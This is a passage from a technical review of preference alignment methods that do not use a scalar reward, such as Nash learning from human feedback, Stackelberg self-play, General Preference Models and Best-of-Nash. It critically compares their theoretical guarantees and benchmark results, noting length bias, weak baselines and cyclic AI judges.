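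The result can be wrong if the sample lacks good responses or the preference model makes mistakes. Let ε now be the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from the original model μ, and let C be the coverage, which is 1 divided by the probability of the least likely response under μ. With at least 4C ln(2/ε) samples, no response wins more than ½ + 1.5εC of comparisons with Best-of-Nash on average.

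If μ produces four responses equally often, C is 4. With an error of one percentage point, about 85 samples then guarantee that no response wins more than 56% of the time. But if some response has a probability of one in a million, C is a million and the theorem requires tens of millions of samples. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method can have a better worst-case bound in terms of ε and C. For open-ended text, the method is therefore guaranteed only to solve the sampled game, as scored by the preference model.

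### Letting one player move second

The von Neumann winner comes from a game in which both players choose at once. Pásztor and colleagues let one player, the Leader, answer first. The other, the Follower, sees that answer and tries to improve on it:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid y)}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

Such a game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Randomising no longer helps the Leader, because the Follower sees the actual answer. Without penalties, the Leader can choose the response whose worst defeat is narrowest. In the four-response example this is B, which loses only to A, with 45% of the votes. A's worst result is 40%, C's is 35% and D's is 0%.

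The Follower answers B with A, A with C and C with B. This is the same endless cycle as before, but it can be useful here because a user who dislikes the first answer can ask for another and see all three serious candidates within three attempts. Pásztor and colleagues prove that a unique solution exists if both players' objectives include a KL penalty and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. They train the two policies together with different learning rates. As with Nash-MD, the proof doesn't show that a neural network will reach the solution.

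*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* has no first player and no opponent. It starts from any response x and repeatedly moves to a new response y with probability

$$K(x,y)\;\propto\;\mu(y)\,\exp\!\big(U(x,y)\big),$$

where U(x, y) is larger the more people prefer y to x. Its final policy is the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time the chain spends at each response. With U(x, y) = 10(P(y ≻ x) − ½) and an even reference policy, the shares in the example are 32% for A, 34% for B, 27% for C and 8% for D. The NLHF equilibrium of the same strength, with τ at 0.1, gives D only 4%. D does better in the chain because B beats it only narrowly, so the chain often moves from B to D even though D loses badly to A.

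Each step shrinks the distance from the stationary distribution by at least a constant factor, however unlikely a response is under μ. The factor depends on how far U is from a sum of two separate scores, one for x and one for y. If U is exactly such a sum, there are no cycles, and a single step gives the RLHF policy. If U is close to such a sum, the chain and NLHF nearly agree, and two steps capture most of the correction for cycles. The theorem requires U to be bounded, so U cannot be the log-odds when a preference is unanimous, such as A over D. The theorem also assumes exact sampling from K, which a trained network would again only approximate.

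### Several criteria, or more than the average

If annotators judge helpfulness and honesty separately, the minimax theorem no longer applies and self-play loses its justification. Zhang and colleagues, in *Back to Blackwell*, avoid the problem with a KL penalty on the opponent, whose best strategy then has an explicit formula. Substituting it leaves an ordinary maximisation for one policy. For each criterion k, the policy's value is

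$$V_k(\pi)=-\beta\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\Big[\exp\!\big(-P_k(\pi\succ y')/\beta\big)\Big],$$

and training raises the lowest of these values for each prompt. If β is very large, V_k is simply the win rate against the reference policy. As β falls, it gives more weight to the opponents that do best. In the earlier case where everyone finds one response more helpful and the other more honest, an even reference policy leads to an even split. The objective is concave in the policy's probabilities, so it has no misleading local maxima there, but this doesn't carry over to the weights of a network.

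Horwitz and colleagues address a different limitation of NLHF, its reliance on average win rates alone. A policy that wins half its comparisons against every opponent counts the same as one that always beats half of them and always loses to the rest. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a risk measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. They prove that self-play with a single policy still leads to the equilibrium for a broad class of such measures, even though the two players' adjusted payoffs may no longer add up to a constant.

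## Do models trained without a scalar reward do better?

Models trained without a scalar reward usually score a few percentage points higher, but on ordinary data little of that gain seems to come from handling cycles. On standard benchmarks, most of the improvement remains when researchers replace the equilibrium with something simpler. These models do clearly better when researchers build a cycle into the preferences.

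### Tests with a built-in cycle

In 2024 Swamy and colleagues tested SPO, their self-play method, on three simulated groups of annotators whose rankings of three options combined into a Condorcet cycle. They compared it with a method that repeatedly fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to new judgements and trained its policy on that reward. For each mix of group sizes they tried, SPO came very close to the von Neumann winner, while the reward-based policy typically settled on a single option.

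They also gave a simulated four-legged robot a cyclic preference about where to finish. Any finishing point lost to points in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the point further from the centre won. No direction is best, so the ideal policy spreads its finishing points evenly around a circle. The robot's finishing point moved in full circles during training, so its behaviour matched the ideal policy only when averaged over training.

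Results were mixed when preferences had no cycles. When a true reward determined every preference, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-based method. When the researchers flipped some judgements at random, SPO did about as well in some environments and noticeably worse in others, probably because a reward model averages out errors over many judgements. The reward-based method also got consistently worse if they stopped updating its reward model partway through training, so fresh data can matter even without cycles. None of these experiments used a language model.

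The General Preference Model, which gives each response several numbers instead of one, passes a similar test on text. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang and colleagues combined UltraFeedback's ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness so that the preferences formed cycles. They trained a General Preference Model and a Bradley–Terry model from the same 2-billion-parameter language model and tested both on pairs left out of training. The General Preference Model was 100% accurate on all four datasets, while the Bradley–Terry model was 50.0% accurate on one and between 61.6% and 62.9% accurate on the others.

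A scalar reward can order at most two of the three pairs in a cycle correctly, so its best possible score is about 67% if every cycle contributes all three pairs. Three of the four reward models came close to that, so the paper understates the Bradley–Terry results by comparing them to random guessing.

Huang and colleagues made the task harder by adding a fourth response that is preferred to all three responses in the cycle. A scalar reward could then get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%. The General Preference Models and the hybrid models, which add an ordinary reward, first learned that the fourth response was dominant, which raised their accuracy from 50% to about 75%. They then learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner and ended up more accurate than a General Preference Model with two circles. A model with only one circle never learned the cycle.

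### Accuracy on ordinary comparisons

Zhang and colleagues compared the General Preference Model with Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses. When both were built on a 2-billion-parameter model, the General Preference Model averaged 82.3% and Bradley–Terry averaged 74.9%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller, with averages of 91.9% and 90.6%.

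Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the harder RewardBench 2 and found almost no difference between General Preference Models and Bradley–Terry. At the smaller size, the better of two General Preference Models scored 56.4% and Bradley–Terry scored 55.9%. At the larger size, both scored 70.1%. Their hybrid scored 57.6% and 71.0%. But removing one of the hybrid's constraints raised the score of a version of the larger model by 0.6 points, so design details can matter nearly as much as the cyclic part.

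A scalar reward could in principle get every answer on these benchmarks right, because it only has to score correct responses above incorrect ones. Any advantage of models trained without one must therefore come from learning ordinary differences in quality better.

### Choosing among sampled responses

Hosseini and colleagues compared a reward model with a preference model, training both from the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. Each then chose among 128 responses per prompt, and an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared the chosen response with the one that people had preferred in the dataset. A random response won 47.0% of the time, the response with the highest reward won 64.0%, and a response drawn from the preference model's von Neumann winner, a method called Best-of-Nash, won 68.0%.

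The gain over the reward is 4.0 percentage points, a relative gain of about 6%. The main experiments used 100 prompts per dataset. If this comparison did too, the gap amounts to four prompts changing from a loss to a win, which could easily be chance.

Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of the preference model from that of the equilibrium. They kept the preference model and the 64 sampled responses but picked the response with the highest Borda score.

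| Dataset | Random response | Highest Borda score | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

The Borda score is a single number per response, yet choosing by it achieves 88% to 96% of the improvement, so most of the benefit comes from sampling many responses and comparing them directly. On the summaries, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion.

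Hosseini and colleagues reply that the two methods agree because most of their samples have a Condorcet winner, and that the Borda score has no guarantee when there isn't one. Any difference between the methods must come from the quarter or so of samples where the response with the highest Borda score isn't a Condorcet winner. If that share also holds for UltraFeedback, the average gain of 3.1 points there corresponds to about 12 points on the prompts where the methods can differ. That would be a substantial benefit from the equilibrium, but about 26 prompts are too few to establish it.

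They also compared Best-of-Nash with fine-tuning by Nash-MD-PG, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The original model scored 34.2% and the fine-tuned one 41.5%, while Best-of-Nash, which used 64 attempts at every prompt, scored 50.5%. Fine-tuning mostly turned losses into draws, and wins rose only from 13% to 14%. Both methods look for an equilibrium, so this result is not evidence for or against scalar rewards.

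### Fine-tuning with different preference models

Zhang and colleagues used the General Preference Model and a Bradley–Terry reward to fine-tune the same 8-billion-parameter language model. They used two self-play methods: SPPO, and a variant called GPO that replaces win rates with log-odds. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, an AI judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. After three rounds, the results were:

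| Preference-model size, method | Length-controlled: Bradley–Terry | Length-controlled: General Preference Model | Uncorrected: Bradley–Terry | Uncorrected: General Preference Model | Extra length of the latter's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 40.0% | 36.1% | 42.1% | 45.6% | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 42.2% | 37.7% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 42.6% | 39.5% | 40.9% | 41.6% | 22% |
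| 8B, GPO | 40.4% | 39.0% | 38.6% | 41.5% | 65% |

The General Preference Model wins all four comparisons before correction for answer length and loses all four after it, so its apparent advantage may come from longer answers. The language model had a length-controlled win rate of 23.1% before training. Self-play with a scalar reward raised this by 17 to 19 points, far more than the difference between the two preference models.

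The hybrid model of Huang and colleagues gives better results. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, it reached 46.8%, against 40.9% for Bradley–Terry with SPPO and 42.1% for the General Preference Model with SPPO. Its best length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.75%. When they used it to train the larger Gemma-2-9B-it, that model's length-controlled score rose from 38.4% to 52.2%. Bradley–Terry with SPPO, however, raised it to 48.8%, three quarters of the same gain.

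The training schedule makes it doubtful that cycles explain the remaining quarter. In round t, it multiplies the reward part of the hybrid by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the first round doubles the reward part and ignores the cyclic part. Even in the third and final round, the weights are about 1.58 and 0.42. This schedule beat constant equal weights by 1.75 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, so giving the cyclic part less weight seems to have helped. But doubling the reward differences also strengthens the training signal, which could explain the improvement. Training on a Bradley–Terry reward with the same multiplier would help to separate these explanations.

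### Nash training against reward-based training

Pásztor and colleagues compared training methods on HelpSteer2, training Qwen2.5-0.5B for 1,000 steps with each. Nash-MD-PG won 60.7% of comparisons with RLOO, a standard reward-based method. But the comparisons were judged by the preference model used to train Nash-MD-PG, which favours that method. The researchers also kept the best of 45 combinations of settings for Nash-MD-PG, but the best of only nine for RLOO. The best Nash-MD-PG setting used an opponent closer to the fixed reference policy than to pure self-play.

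In the paper that introduced the Stackelberg method, the Leader tied with Nash-MD-PG at 50.3%, while the Follower, which improves the Leader's answer, beat Nash-MD-PG 59.4% of the time. The Follower's advantage requires extra computation, because a second response must be generated after reading the first.

At 8 billion parameters, the Leader had a length-controlled win rate of 35.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, slightly above the 33.4% of a DPO model trained from the same starting point. Without length control, the DPO model's win rate was much higher, at 40.2% against 25.6%. The DPO model also followed verifiable instructions more accurately on the IFEval benchmark, at 75.2% against 71.7%. However, it was trained on answers and feedback from frontier models, so the two runs differ in data as well as method.

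*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang et al.) offers a more useful ablation. Its method, PROSPER, trains on checklists of criteria written for each prompt and concentrates on the criterion where the policy does worst. The reward-based baseline scores each response separately on every item and takes a weighted sum. Both use the same optimiser and start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
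|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4% | 25.3% |
| Checklist reward | 42.5% | 17.2% |
| PROSPER with one overall judgement | 44.2% | 38.2% |
| PROSPER with a fixed opponent | 47.6% | 33.6% |
| PROSPER | 49.2% | 37.6% |

With a fixed opponent, each response has a fixed win rate on each criterion, so the method works much like ordinary training with several rewards. This version still achieves 76% of PROSPER's gain on Arena-Hard and 68% on AlpacaEval. The rest of the gain comes from choosing a harder opponent, which is some evidence that the game-theoretic part helps. On AlpacaEval, a single overall judgement does slightly better than separate criteria. The checklist reward is also a weak baseline, since it barely improves the original model on one benchmark and makes it worse on the other.

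### Nash training without cycles

An experiment with image generators is the clearest case of a gain that can't come from handling cycles. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two diffusion models. For each prompt, they generated eight images, ranked them with five automatic scorers, and kept the images with the best and worst average rank as a pair. Averaging the ranks is Borda scoring, with the five scorers as annotators. Because each prompt supplies only one pair, its preferences can't contain a cycle.

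Their Nash method still beat online DPO, which also trained on newly generated images. On prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, the Nash method's images won an average of 78.5% of comparisons with those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, while DPO's won 74.8%. For the larger SDXL, the figures were 77.7% and 74.2%. The same five scorers judged the results, so these figures don't show whether people would prefer the images.

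The improvement seems to come from keeping each new policy close to both the original model and the previous round's policy. Staying close only to the original gives DPO, and staying close only to the previous policy gives pure self-play. Weighting the two equally did best overall. Hu and colleagues also tried a squared loss from earlier Nash methods, which did substantially worse than the logistic loss DPO uses. They explain that the squared loss assumes labels drawn at random according to preference probabilities, whereas their pairs always put the better-ranked image first.

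### What the benchmarks measure

Almost all the language-model results depend on AI judges, whose preferences can be cyclic. Zhang and colleagues tested PROSPER's training judge, Qwen3-14B, for cycles on 100 prompts. The judge often produced cycles when there were enough responses to compare. Asking it about one checklist item at a time made cycles less common but didn't eliminate them.

Cycles also make the win rate against a fixed opponent, such as AlpacaEval's reference model, a poor test of an equilibrium, because a von Neumann winner is guaranteed only to win at least half of its comparisons against any opponent. In the four-response example, if the reference always answered A, a policy that always answered C would win 60% of comparisons, while the von Neumann winner would win only 50%. But the policy that always answered C would lose to B, which gets 65% of the votes against C. A policy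 can therefore have a high benchmark score and still be easy to beat, and a lower score doesn't show that Nash training failed.

A direct test would train a new opponent against each finished policy and measure how often the opponent wins. Round-robin tournaments come closer to this than comparisons with a fixed reference do. In one tournament, PROSPER beat the original model about three quarters of the time and the checklist-reward policy about two thirds of the time. But the judge was again the one PROSPER had trained on, and the tournament included only a handful of opponents.

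### Costs and deployment

Direct comparison takes a lot of compute. To choose among 128 responses, a reward model makes 128 evaluations, while a model that reads two responses at a time makes 8,128. Picking the response with the highest Borda score from the full table takes as many evaluations as Best-of-Nash, which must also solve the game. The General Preference Model and the hybrid avoid this extra computation.

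Solving the game adds computation time. The time for Best-of-Nash's linear program grows roughly as N^3.5 for N responses, whereas each self-play update in Nash Mirror Descent takes time proportional to N². In the experiments, Nash Mirror Descent's running time stayed nearly flat as N increased, and its win rates were within about two points of Best-of-Nash's.

Fine-tuning moves most of the computation into training. Self-play on language models needs at least two responses per prompt. PROSPER samples four, and its judge scores each pair on each checklist item five times to reduce noise. Training can also become unstable. In the third round of GPO with the 8-billion-parameter General Preference Model, average answer length rose by more than half and the length-controlled win rate fell by nearly two points. The Bradley–Terry run's win rate fell by 1.4 points in the same round, although its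 answers hardly grew.

The language models in these training experiments have at most 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the gains persist in the largest models. They also aren't evidence that any developer has deployed a model trained this way.
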